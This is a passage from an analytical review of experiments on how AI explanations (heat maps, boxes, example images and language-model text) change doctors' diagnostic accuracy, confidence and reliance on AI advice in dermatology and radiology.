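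Chanda and colleagues don't split confidence in either of these ways in the article, but they have published the participants' individual answers, so others could do it. A strict test of calibration would need more than these answers, because a participant who rates their confidence 8 out of 10 doesn't necessarily expect to be right 80% of the time.

When the system had strong evidence for at least one feature, explanations raised the doctors' confidence from 7.54 to 7.82. When it had only "some evidence", they raised it from 7.47 to 7.69. Trust rose from 6.74 to 6.95 in the cases with strong evidence and from 6.67 to 6.96 in the others. The doctors gained nearly as much confidence, and at least as much trust, from explanations that the system had labelled as weak. If the system was wrong more often in those cases, as it probably was, some of the added confidence was unwarranted.

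An average can conceal this. In an invented example, a dermatologist diagnoses 100 lesions. She says she is 90% sure of 50 of them and gets 45 right, and 60% sure of the other 50 and gets 30 right. She is perfectly calibrated, with an average confidence of 75% and 75 correct diagnoses.

She then sees explanations, which don't change any of her diagnoses. For 20 of the doubtful lesions, the explanation matches her own reasons, and she raises her confidence from 60% to 90%. But only 12 of those 20 diagnoses are right, the same share as before. She now says she is 90% sure of her diagnoses for 70 lesions, but only 57 of them (81%) are right.

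A better explanation would help the dermatologist sort the doubtful lesions. She might become 75% sure of her diagnosis for 20 of them and get 15 right, while her confidence drops to 50% for the other 30, of which she also gets 15 right.

| | No explanation | Explanation that reassures | Explanation that sorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Average confidence | 75% | 81% | 75% |
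| Average confidence when right | 78% | 82.8% | 79% |
| Average confidence when wrong | 66% | 75.6% | 63% |

The reassuring explanation raises the dermatologist's confidence twice as much when she is wrong as when she is right. The sorting explanation is more useful, but it leaves her average confidence unchanged. Raising that average would spoil her calibration, because a well-calibrated doctor's average confidence equals her accuracy and should rise only if her accuracy does.

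Doctors have responded similarly to wrong advice. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study, general practitioners judged skin lesions before and after seeing advice from a fictitious AI. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. The study compared diagnoses before and after advice, so it doesn't show what an explanation would add.

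### Trust as a condition of use

Chanda and colleagues argue that trust matters in practice because doctors are more likely to follow advice from a system they trust, and even an accurate system does no good if doctors ignore it. Explanations could therefore lead more doctors to adopt such a system. An earlier large study had found that dermatologists mostly ignored the explanations it gave them.

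Explanations could raise average accuracy by persuading more dermatologists to use the system, even if they did not improve the judgement of doctors who already use it. The AI's diagnosis alone raised accuracy by about 6 points. If explanations increased the share of dermatologists using such a system from 40% to 60%, average accuracy across all dermatologists would rise by about 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points.

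The study did not test this, because everyone in it received the AI's advice and nobody had to decide whether to adopt the system. The argument also applies only to a good system. Attractive explanations could lead doctors to put as much trust in a system that performs badly on a new hospital's patients. The later version's balanced accuracy fell from 86.5% to 76.9% on images from a clinic outside its training data. In a doctoral thesis, Rosenbacke (2025) reviewed studies of clinicians and found that they trusted systems more when given explanations, but explanations could also lead them to rely on a system too much.

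### When the doctor and the system make the same mistake

If a dermatologist trusts a system because it gives the same reasons she would, that trust offers little protection when those reasons lead to the wrong diagnosis. For example, an early melanoma can have only one pattern and one colour. The dermatologist concludes that it is a nevus, and the system gives the same diagnosis for the same reason. Because the system describes the lesion accurately and outlines the right area, she sees no reason to doubt herself, and the matching explanation makes her more confident in her mistake.

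Rosenbacke, Melhus and Mckee (2025) call this *false confirmation* in *AI and XAI second opinion* and think doctors would find it very hard to detect. Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler (2024) had already raised the problem in *False conflict and false confirmation errors are crucial components of AI accuracy*, a response to the first melanoma study. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) replied for the Heidelberg group with a breakdown of 1,508 cases, which compares each doctor's unaided diagnosis in the first round with their diagnosis in the third, after advice with explanations.

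| Unaided diagnosis and AI advice | Cases | Doctor right after explained advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 853 | 795 (93%) |
| Doctor wrong, AI right | 359 | 199 (55%) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong | 146 | 82 (56%) |
| Both wrong | 150 | 19 (13%) |

When the AI made the same mistake as a doctor, the doctor kept the wrong diagnosis in 131 of 150 cases. These 131 cases account for almost a third of the 413 wrong diagnoses that remained. Doctors also switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one in 64 of 146 cases.

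We can't tell from the counts how much of this the explanations caused, because doctors also keep mistakes they share with an AI when it gives no explanation. They did so 99% of the time in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (2020). Only one comparison in the reply isolates the effect of explanations. It covers the 359 cases where the doctor had been wrong and the AI was right. Doctors still erred in 170 of them after seeing only the AI's diagnosis, and in 160 after also seeing its explanation.

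Agreement is still useful evidence. The doctors were right in 66% of cases on their own, and in 85% of the cases where the AI independently gave the same diagnosis (853 of 1,003). So a doctor should become more confident when the AI agrees with her, but she should not treat its diagnosis as a wholly independent second opinion. If the mistakes of doctors and AI had been unrelated, they would have coincided in about 100 cases instead of 150. Some lesions are probably hard for anyone to diagnose correctly, so this excess doesn't prove that training the network on dermatologists' features made it repeat their mistakes.

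The design does make that more likely. According to the published *Peer Review File*, a reviewer asked whether the researchers could steer the AI's attention towards human preference, given that trust grows with overlap. They answered that they had already designed the system that way. This gives doctors reasons they can check, but the researchers acknowledge that the network may lose the ability to recognise patterns that people don't see. Those patterns might have exposed some shared mistakes.

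Expertise may not protect doctors from shared mistakes either. In the bachelor's thesis *Why Better Information Does Not Ensure Better Decisions*, Victor Rosenbacke (2026) analysed 4,905 dermatologist decisions and found that no skill group reliably caught these mistakes. That number equals 109 doctors times 15 images times three rounds, so this is probably the same data again rather than independent confirmation.

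Wies and colleagues also confirm their critics' claim that the best doctors lost accuracy. The 15 best made 26 wrong diagnoses without AI and 38 with explained AI. However, the researchers chose these doctors by their first-round scores, so some had probably been lucky and would have done worse the next time anyway.

Rosenbacke, Melhus and Mckee advise doctors to reach their own diagnosis before consulting the AI, and to examine its explanations critically. Deciding first may keep the AI from misleading the doctor, but it doesn't correct a mistake she has already made. To catch one, she would need to know how much weight to give an explanation that matches her own reasons. Chanda and colleagues tested whether doctors trusted the AI more when its reasons overlapped with theirs, but not whether a shared diagnosis was more likely to be right when they did. If so, doctors would have good reason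 to trust the system more in those cases.

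## Marked regions against similar cases on chest X-rays

The Heidelberg melanoma system both outlined features on the image and named them in text, so the results don't show which part of the explanation affected the dermatologists. Experiments with chest X-rays have compared forms of explanation more directly. Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and other researchers, mostly at Johns Hopkins University, published one of these experiments in *Radiology* in November 2024. They compared marking the region that supports a diagnosis with showing a typical case of the disease beside the patient's X-ray.

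### A box or a typical case

The researchers registered their plan in advance and recruited 220 US physicians between April and September 2022. Of these, 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine. Three-quarters of the physicians were residents, and the median time in practice was three years.

Each physician judged eight cases. For each one, they read a short history, such as a 63-year-old man with a cough, opened the X-ray, and then saw advice from ChestAId, an AI that the researchers described as about as accurate as an expert. They could accept, modify or reject the advice. ChestAId was fictional, and radiologists had prepared its advice and explanations. For each physician, the researchers randomly picked six cases to have correct advice and two to have wrong advice.

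Some physicians saw a box around the abnormal area. The others saw an X-ray of another patient with the disease named in the advice, and a note that the AI had found the two images similar. The advice also came with a confidence score between 65% and 94%, which the researchers chose at random, so advice with a higher score was no more likely to be correct.

The table shows accuracy and the average time that physicians spent on the advice. The accuracy figures come from *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal.

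| Advice | Accuracy with box | Accuracy with typical case | Time with box | Time with typical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

Physicians with boxes did 7.5 points better when the advice was right, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They did 2.5 points worse when the advice was wrong, but this could easily be chance. In a rough calculation that treats every answer as independent, the true difference for wrong advice ranges from 11 points worse to 6 points better.

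Physicians diagnosed about 89% of cases accurately with correct advice and 25% with wrong advice. Harder cases can't explain this 64-point gap, because some physicians saw each X-ray with correct advice and others saw it with wrong advice. But the physicians did not record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from correct advice helping them and how much from wrong advice misleading them.

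The study also had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so it's unclear whether the boxes helped physicians or the typical cases hindered them. Pneumonia looks different in different patients, so a physician might reject a correct diagnosis because her patient's X-ray doesn't resemble the example.

The results for single cases suggest the boxes helped. When the advice was correct, their biggest advantages were for a rib fracture (64% against 46%) and a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest (97% against 80%). In the other six cases, the advantage was at most nine percentage points. A box shows the physician where this patient's rib is broken, but a physician given an X-ray of someone else's broken rib still has to find the fracture.

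When three-quarters of the advice was right, physicians' overall accuracy was about 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with typical cases. On these estimates, boxes would lead to higher accuracy than typical cases for any system that is right more than a quarter of the time, even though they did not measurably help physicians reject wrong advice.

### Simple trust

The researchers also combined agreement and speed into a measure of reliance without verification, which they call *simple trust*. It is the percentage agreement between a physician's diagnosis and the advice, divided by the seconds the physician spent considering the advice. Quick agreement gives a high positive number, quick disagreement a negative one, and slow decisions of either kind a number near zero.

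Simple trust was higher with boxes than with typical cases, by 1.37 when the advice was right and by 1.32 when it was wrong. The researchers conclude that boxes may make physicians too ready to accept wrong advice. RSNA quotes Paul Yi, one of the senior researchers, as saying that relying too much on the computer is a problem.

The measure can't distinguish a physician who skips checking from one who has less to read. A box on an X-ray that the physician has already studied takes less time to look at than a whole new X-ray. Two physicians who agree completely with correct advice, one after 19.0 seconds and the other after 22.7, would score 100/19.0 ≈ 5.3 and 100/22.7 ≈ 4.4. That difference of 0.9 is well over half of the 1.37, although both made the same decision.

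I think the evidence for over-reliance on boxes is therefore weaker than the press release implies. Physicians with boxes decided faster, but they did not make detectably worse decisions when the advice was wrong. The website had a button for reopening the X-ray after the advice appeared, and counting how often physicians pressed it would measure checking more directly.

The times in the table are more worrying for both forms of explanation, because physicians spent about as long on wrong advice as on right advice. There is no sign that a wrong box or an unsuitable example made them stop and think.

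The form of explanation had no significant effect on physicians' confidence or on how useful they found the advice, so a hospital that chose between the two displays by asking its doctors would have missed the difference in accuracy.

### Arrows on advice that was always right

An earlier experiment did include advice without an explanation. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) report on 223 physicians in the US and Canada. The group included 106 radiologists and 117 internists or emergency physicians, who often have to read X-rays at night or at weekends when no radiologist is available.

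Every physician saw eight X-rays, each with written findings and a diagnosis. On four of them, chosen at random, arrows pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. The researchers told about half of the physicians that the advice came from an AI and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist, but a radiologist on the team had written all of it. They analysed only six cases, because one X-ray was normal and had nothing to point at, and a technical fault removed the arrows from another.

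Arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among internists and emergency physicians (*P* = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among radiologists (*P* = 0.12). The internists and emergency physicians reached 86.8% with arrows and the AI label, close to the 88.0% that radiologists reached with the human label and no arrows.

Gaube and colleagues conclude that physicians without radiology training benefit most. They may be right, but a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other don't show that the gains differ. The 95% interval for the 2.3-point difference between the gains, calculated from the two *P* values, is roughly −5 to 9. The radiologists also had less room to improve. In the hardest case, where they made more mistakes, arrows seemed to help them considerably too.

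A more serious limitation is that all the advice was right. Gaube and colleagues counted a diagnosis as accurate if the physician agreed with the advice, with or without a slight modification. A physician who accepted all the advice without looking at the X-rays would have scored 100%. The study shows that arrows made physicians agree with correct advice more often, but it can't show whether arrows would also make them accept wrong advice.

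Gaube and colleagues acknowledge this. They wanted to test an ideal case, and they feared a few errors among only eight X-rays would make the adviser look incompetent. They expect their participants would have followed wrong advice too, because physicians in their previous study often did so with the same cases. Prinster and Mahmood's team also took its cases from that study, so the accuracy of about 25% it found for wrong advice is a fair indication of what Gaube and colleagues would have found if some of their advice had been wrong.

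### Explanations that are right when the advice is wrong

Radiologists made the explanations in both of these experiments. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) instead used a neural network's output, including its mistakes, and measured separately whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct.

The 85 participants, mostly from the UK and Romania, were medical students and doctors who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays in four sets of 20: one with no explanation, one with a Grad-CAM heat map, one with a written explanation, and one with both. The AI suggested a single finding for each X-ray, such as pneumonia, and the participant answered "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". The AI was right in 70% of cases. Participants believed they were using four different AIs, but the same network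 made all the diagnoses. The best-performing fifth earned double pay.

The written explanations came from a model trained on sentences from radiology reports, not from a large language model. This model received each diagnosis from the network and then wrote an explanation for it, so it would also write in support of a wrong diagnosis.

Three radiologists rated the correctness of each explanation from 1 to 7. If the AI's diagnosis was wrong, they rated how well the explanation pointed to signs that would matter for that diagnosis. An explanation could therefore score well by describing something that was on the X-ray, even though the patient had a different disease. The radiologists did not assess whether the explanations reflected how the network reached its diagnoses.

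Kayser and colleagues split the explanations into a more correct half and a less correct half, which gives four combinations. Each table cell includes an example from the study.

| | More correct explanation | Less correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | Convincing (pneumonia) | Confusing (aspiration, in which food or fluid enters the lungs) |
| Wrong advice | Misleading (alveolar haemorrhage, bleeding into the air sacs) | Revealing (atelectasis) |

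Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Effects of explanations appeared only when Kayser and colleagues analysed each combination separately.

In the convincing and revealing cases, where the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, participants did best with a heat map and text together, with an estimated accuracy of 83.6%, compared with 79.1% for heat maps alone, 77.3% for no explanation and 76.5% for text alone. Elsewhere the paper gives the combination's gain over no explanation as 4.3 points rather than 6.3. In the confusing and misleading cases, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points and the combination by 3.9, though the second figure narrowly missed statistical significance.

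Text explanations alone mainly made participants more likely to agree with the AI. They accepted its finding 67.3% of the time with text, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy with text was 6.2 percentage points lower than with heat maps and 7.3 points lower than with text and heat maps together. In the misleading cases, they were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI with text than with no explanation. The same tendency helped them in the confusing cases, where they accepted correct advice despite a poor text explanation and did 6.6 points better than with heat maps.

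Kayser and colleagues ran many comparisons, and some of these effects are no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The benefit of the combination in matching cases remains significant.

On average, participants ranked text first, just ahead of the combination, and heat maps last, below no explanation. Respondents in Wagner and Schlippe's survey also ranked heat maps last for understandability. Participants estimated that the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, though both were equally accurate. Their distrust of heat maps may have been useful. When they correctly rejected the AI's advice, they rated less correct heat maps as more useful, but there was no such pattern in their ratings of text.

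Heat maps did better here than in the Michigan trial, even though the Michigan maps were more obviously wrong. One reason may be that Kayser and colleagues asked participants after every X-ray how useful the explanation had been in deciding whether the AI was right, partly to make them engage with it. Clinical software rarely includes such a question.

### A true description can support the wrong diagnosis

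In the misleading cases, checking the explanation against the X-ray would not have protected a doctor. If the AI's written explanation bases a pneumonia diagnosis on haze low in the lung, the doctor will find the haze even if heart failure caused it.

She also needs to ask how much the sign favours pneumonia over heart failure. Suppose the two diseases are equally likely beforehand, and that haze appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 70% of those with heart failure (both figures are invented). Seeing it raises the probability of pneumonia only to

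0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 53%.

If the AI had pointed to a sign that appears in 60% of pneumonia patients and 10% of heart-failure patients, the probability of pneumonia would have risen to 86%. Both explanations would be correct by the radiologists' standard, but only the second gives the doctor much reason to accept the diagnosis. None of the displays in these experiments showed which other diseases would produce the same sign.

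The harm misleading explanations do in practice depends on how common they are. Kayser and colleagues selected X-rays so that good and bad explanations appeared about equally often. They point out that explanations of wrong advice normally contain much less correct information than explanations of right advice, so misleading cases should be rarer in a clinic than in their study.

Their estimates give a rough idea of how rare they need to be. If a share *m* of explanations match the advice in quality, the combination of text and heat map changes average accuracy by

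6.3 × *m* − 3.9 × (1 − *m*),

which is positive when *m* is above 38% (or 48% with the smaller estimate of the gain). Heat maps alone gain only 1.8 points in matching cases and lose 4.9 in the others, so they need *m* to be above 73%. These thresholds are uncertain because the estimates behind them are, but they suggest that a hospital should find out how often a system's explanations match its advice before showing them to doctors.

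### Asking the doctor to make the comparison

A doctor who can accept an explanation at a glance may not check it. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) describes a system meant to make checking part of the task. It shows the AI's diagnosis with four X-rays that physicians have confirmed as examples of it, and the doctor has to judge whether her patient's X-ray belongs with them. The method is called "2-factor" because it works only if the system retrieves suitable images and the doctor recognises the same disease in her patient.

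The system selects the examples by their label, so in CheXplain's terms they are a justification.

Sixty-nine US physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 X-rays, choosing from 14 options. They diagnosed three without AI, three with the AI's diagnosis alone, three with the diagnosis and an optional heat map, and three with the diagnosis and the four examples. The AI diagnosed two-thirds of the X-rays correctly.

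| What the physician saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% |

When the AI was right, accuracy was higher with the examples, but only by four or five points, and each of these figures has a margin of error of about 12 points. When the AI was wrong, the examples made no difference. Solomon and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 70% with the examples, but that figure covers only the cases where the AI was right. Across all the X-rays, the figures in the table imply about 55%, compared with 52% for the diagnosis alone.

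Solomon and colleagues also report that when physicians felt unsure, they were right about 30% of the time with the examples, 15% with the diagnosis alone and 10% with a heat map. Each physician saw just three X-rays in each condition, so these figures can be based on only a few answers. The physicians rated their confidence after seeing the AI's help, so the unsure answers in one condition may have come from harder X-rays than those in another.

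Wrong advice did no visible harm in this study. Solomon and colleagues take this as a sign that physicians relied on their own expertise, but a simpler explanation is that the X-rays the AI got wrong were hard. Physicians without AI diagnosed only 24% of them correctly, so there were few correct diagnoses for wrong advice to change. In Prinster and Mahmood's experiment, by contrast, the wrong advice came with X-rays that most physicians diagnosed correctly when given correct advice.

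Typical cases did worse than boxes in one experiment, while four examples did slightly better than heat maps in the other, though that difference could be due to chance. The results may also differ because a radiologist had drawn the boxes around the right place, whereas a network computed the heat maps, which some physicians may never have opened.

The experiment was a weak test of the idea, because nothing required the physicians to compare the images. They could read the AI's diagnosis, ignore the four examples and choose the same diagnosis from the list. The examples also showed only the disease the AI had proposed, which encourages a doctor to look for similarities. A stricter version could hide the diagnosis at first, show unlabelled examples of two easily confused diseases, and ask the doctor which group her patient's X-ray resembles. If she chose the group that the AI hadn't, she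 would have a reason to doubt the AI's diagnosis before seeing it. This would take longer, and nobody in these four experiments tried it.

### Radiologists and other physicians

The table compares the four designs. Differences marked with an asterisk could easily be due to chance.

| Study | Participants | Share of advice that was right | Explanations compared | Effect with right advice | Effect with wrong advice |
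|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prinster and Mahmood's team | 132 radiologists, 88 other physicians | 75% | Box, typical case | Box 7.5 points better | Box 2.5 points worse* |
| Gaube and colleagues | 106 radiologists, 117 other physicians | 100% | None, arrows | Arrows 5.7 points better for other physicians, 3.4 for radiologists* | Not tested |
| Kayser and colleagues | 85 students and doctors, no specialist radiologists | 70% | None, heat map, text, both | Depends on the explanation's correctness | Text 6.2 points worse than heat map |
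| Solomon and colleagues | 25 radiologists, 44 other physicians | 67% | None, heat map, four examples | Examples 5 points better than none* | No difference |

Prinster and Mahmood's team found the clearest sign that expertise matters. When the advice was right, internists and emergency physicians did better with boxes than with typical cases only if the AI's stated confidence was high, while radiologists did so only if it was low. The researchers suggest that high-confidence advice with a box swayed the internists and emergency physicians, while radiologists distrusted low-confidence advice that came with only a typical case for comparison.

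The explanations also changed with the stated confidence. At 80% or above, the box fitted the abnormality more tightly and the comparison image showed a more classic, less subtle example of the disease than at lower scores. Radiologists may have rejected correct advice because the example was unconvincing, regardless of the stated confidence.

The confidence scores were random, so a physician who was more easily persuaded when the score was 90% than when it was 70% was responding to a number that carried no information. A high score would have persuaded her just as well when the advice was wrong. The experiment had too few cases with wrong advice to test this separately for each kind of physician.

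Experts can benefit from marked regions too. Heat maps helped the radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' experiment, and arrows seemed to help radiologists with the hardest case in Gaube and colleagues' study.

Radiologists may also be better at sensing poor advice. In Prinster and Mahmood's experiment, radiologists rated correct advice 1.23 points more useful than incorrect advice, on a scale from −4 to 4. The difference for internists and emergency physicians was only 0.39. Radiologists may still accept advice they find less useful, though, and the physicians as a whole were right only a quarter of the time when the advice was incorrect.

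## Explanations written by language models

Large language models such as GPT-4 write longer and more fluent explanations than the model in Kayser and colleagues' experiment, and they can describe each step from a patient's symptoms to a diagnosis. Two experiments from 2026 seem to have given conflicting results on whether this helps doctors. In one, radiologists made more accurate diagnoses with a step-by-step explanation than with only an answer. In the other, primary care doctors gained no more from a prediction with a written explanation than from the prediction alone.

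### Radiologists with step-by-step advice

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 101 US radiologists who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, using a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans for each. They typed their answers instead of choosing from a list.

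A control group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The bare answer gave a diagnosis with little or no reasoning. The *differential diagnosis* listed the five most likely diseases in order, with a short justification for each. The chain-of-thought explanation led step by step to a single diagnosis.

| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) |
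|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% (80% counting all five) | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Chain of thought | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists given chain-of-thought explanations also did 7.2 points better than those given only the answers (interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped the radiologists find and correct the model's errors.

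The middle column suggests a simpler explanation. The researchers used a different prompt for each format, and this changed GPT-4's diagnoses as well as its explanations. One patient, a 59-year-old woman with melanoma of the eye, had a painful eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket and tumours in her liver. GPT-4 gave the correct diagnosis when asked to explain it step by step, but when asked for a differential diagnosis, it put "metastatic carcinoma" first and left melanoma out of its five suggestions. A radiologist who copied the advice without reading the reasons would have done better with the chain of thought.

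### Whether the radiologists caught more errors

Radiologists did not reject more wrong diagnoses when they could read the model's reasoning, which suggests that the reasoning did not expose the errors. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, they followed the advice 30.4% of the time with a chain of thought and 30.6% of the time with only the answer.

Radiologists shown a differential diagnosis followed the model's wrong advice 80.0% of the time, even though the right disease was second on the list in three of the seven cases where the first was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from considering other diseases. The chain of thought was much safer than the differential diagnosis, but no better than a bare answer at helping radiologists to reject errors.

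The published percentages and the sizes of the groups are enough to work out where the advantage of 7.2 points came from.

| | Bare answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 480 | 460 |
| Answers for which GPT-4's advice was right | 360 | 368 |
| Of these, answers that followed the advice | 320 (88.9%) | 340 (92.4%) |
| Right advice followed, as a share of all answers | 66.7% | 73.9% |

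The whole advantage is the 7.2-point difference between the two figures in the last row. About 4.4 of those points arise because GPT-4 was right in one more case out of 20, and the other 2.8 because radiologists followed correct advice slightly more often. Correct answers to cases with wrong advice must have made up about the same share in both groups, so they added nothing to the difference.

A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis must still find the right one. Spitzer and colleagues note that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists. The radiologists given chain-of-thought explanations therefore scored below 80%, which means they found the right diagnosis in fewer than a third of the cases where the advice was wrong.

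Spitzer and colleagues tried to adjust for the quality of the advice with a regression that accounted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. Radiologists still did better with the chain of thought than with the bare answer (*P* = 0.016). This fits the 2.8 points and suggests that the format had some effect of its own. But a longer and more persuasive text could produce the same effect even if no one checked it. The chain-of-thought advice averaged 189 words, three times as many as the bare answer.

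Some evidence also suggests that the radiologists were not checking the steps closely. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 94.0% of the time when the chain of thought contained a mistake and 90.8% of the time when it contained none. Careful readers should have been more hesitant when the reasoning contained mistakes, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different cases.

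In another check, Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Accuracy was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the bare answer, 94.0% with the chain of thought and 95.8% with the differential diagnosis. The chain of thought no longer had a significant benefit. They point out that this check removes the cases where the AI's help made the most difference.

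The check also leaves out nearly all the errors that radiologists could have caught. The percentages fit a set of only eight cases, and accuracy was so high in all three AI groups that GPT-4 must have been right in nearly all of them. The check shows that the format matters little when the advice is right, but not whether the chain of thought helps radiologists notice wrong advice. The nearly identical rates of 30.4% and 30.6% are better evidence on that question.

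### The same predictions with four kinds of explanation

To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers have to keep the AI's diagnosis the same while changing what appears beside it. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with photographs of skin, using diagnoses from networks they had trained. Participants saw one of four displays: the prediction and its confidence score alone, a Grad-CAM heat map, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation.

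GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it the photograph and the network's diagnosis, whether right or wrong, and told it to explain the reason for that diagnosis. GPT-4V had no part in the diagnosis, so its explanations were justifications written afterwards.

*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a new title. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the main effects on lay people as about 13% and 21%, which match the preprint. A Japanese summary by TechFeed gives the same numbers of participants as the preprint. The detailed figures below come from the preprint.

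In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. The AI was right about ten of them. Without the AI, participants were right 69.7% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
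| Grad-CAM heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Displays that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong, as would be expected if the explanations mainly made people more willing to defer to the AI. Written explanations had the largest effect in both directions. When the AI was wrong, they did more harm than the bare prediction, and the difference was statistically significant (*P* = 0.035).

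People still did best overall with written explanations because the AI was usually right. Compared with the bare prediction, a written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If *a* is the share of cases the AI gets right, the average effect is

4.8 × *a* − 6.5 × (1 − *a*),

which is positive for any AI that is right more than about 58% of the time.

Lay people also had trouble recognising poor explanations. Three dermatologists rated the quality of each explanation. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, participants did 11.7 points better with text than with a heat map. They seem to have noticed when a heat map was unconvincing, but not when a text was.

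The written explanations rarely mentioned signs that were absent from the photograph. In one case the network mistook an unusual-looking mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that one half did not match the other. That was a fair description, but a harmless mole can be lopsided too. Written explanations also made people more confident in their wrong answers, according to *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT article (Zewe, 2026).

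### Primary care doctors

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task. The doctors saw a photograph with no medical history and typed in up to three diagnoses. Ten of the 12 photographs showed one of four conditions: eczema, pityriasis rosea (a rash that usually clears up by itself), Lyme disease or a lymphoma of the skin. The AI was right in about 80% of cases.

Adding a written explanation to the prediction did not visibly help doctors. The share of cases in which the doctor's first diagnosis was right rose by 25.8 percentage points with only the prediction and by 17.7 points with the explanation as well. Zewe reports that clinicians did best with only the prediction, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better.

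The two experiments barely conflict on this point. Excluding the effect of better advice, the chain of thought benefited radiologists by about 2.8 points, which is compatible with Xu and colleagues' interval. The experiments also differed in that the radiologists read images from their own specialty with a description of the patient, while the primary care doctors had a single photograph from another specialty. GPT-4 wrote the radiologists' explanations together with its own diagnoses, whereas GPT-4V wrote explanations supporting whatever diagnosis it was given.

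### Whether the doctors resisted wrong advice

Wrong predictions hardly changed the doctors' accuracy with any of the four displays. Xu and colleagues think medical expertise protected the doctors. In Zewe's article, Xu says that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their own training, so they catch bad explanations.

In this experiment, however, the diagnosis that the doctors had in mind was usually wrong. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases. Wrong advice lowers accuracy only when it persuades someone to give up a right answer:

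loss = share right beforehand × share of right answers given up.

Lay people lost 21.1 points of accuracy with written explanations. If their unaided accuracy was about the same on every image, they gave up about 30% of their right answers (0.697 × 0.30 ≈ 0.21). Doctors who were just as easily misled would have lost only about 3.5 points (0.115 × 0.30 ≈ 0.035).

The study was too small to detect such a loss. About 38 doctors saw written explanations, and each received about 2.5 wrong predictions, which gives roughly 95 judgements of wrong predictions. At 11.5% accuracy, the doctors would have got about 11 of these right, and a 30% loss would be about three answers.

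Accuracy also can't show whether a doctor replaced her own mistake with the AI's. Suppose a patient has a lymphoma, the doctor thinks it is eczema and the AI suggests Lyme disease. If she changes her answer to Lyme disease, the AI has misled her, but her accuracy stays the same because both answers are wrong.

The doctors often did not put the AI's correct diagnoses first either. With AI, their first diagnosis was right in about 33% of cases, while the AI was right in about 80%, so they put its diagnosis first in at most about four in ten of the cases where it was right. Many seem to have listed it second or third, because the share of cases where any of their three answers was right rose from 16.1% to about 60%. Some of their apparent resistance to errors may therefore have been a general reluctance to put the AI's answer first.

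The comparison with students is better evidence that experience matters, because both groups did the same task. Xu and colleagues gave the task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. They called participants *deferential* if they got some answers right when the AI was right but none when it was wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors (interval 0.4 to 13.0).

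This measure also depends on ability. A doctor who ignored the AI but was right 11.5% of the time would still have about a 74% chance of getting every wrong-advice case wrong. She would then count as deferential if she got any of the other cases right. Students who knew less dermatology than the doctors would be more likely to meet the definition even if they relied on the AI no more than the doctors did. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice. Xu and colleagues interpret this finding as a sign that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead.

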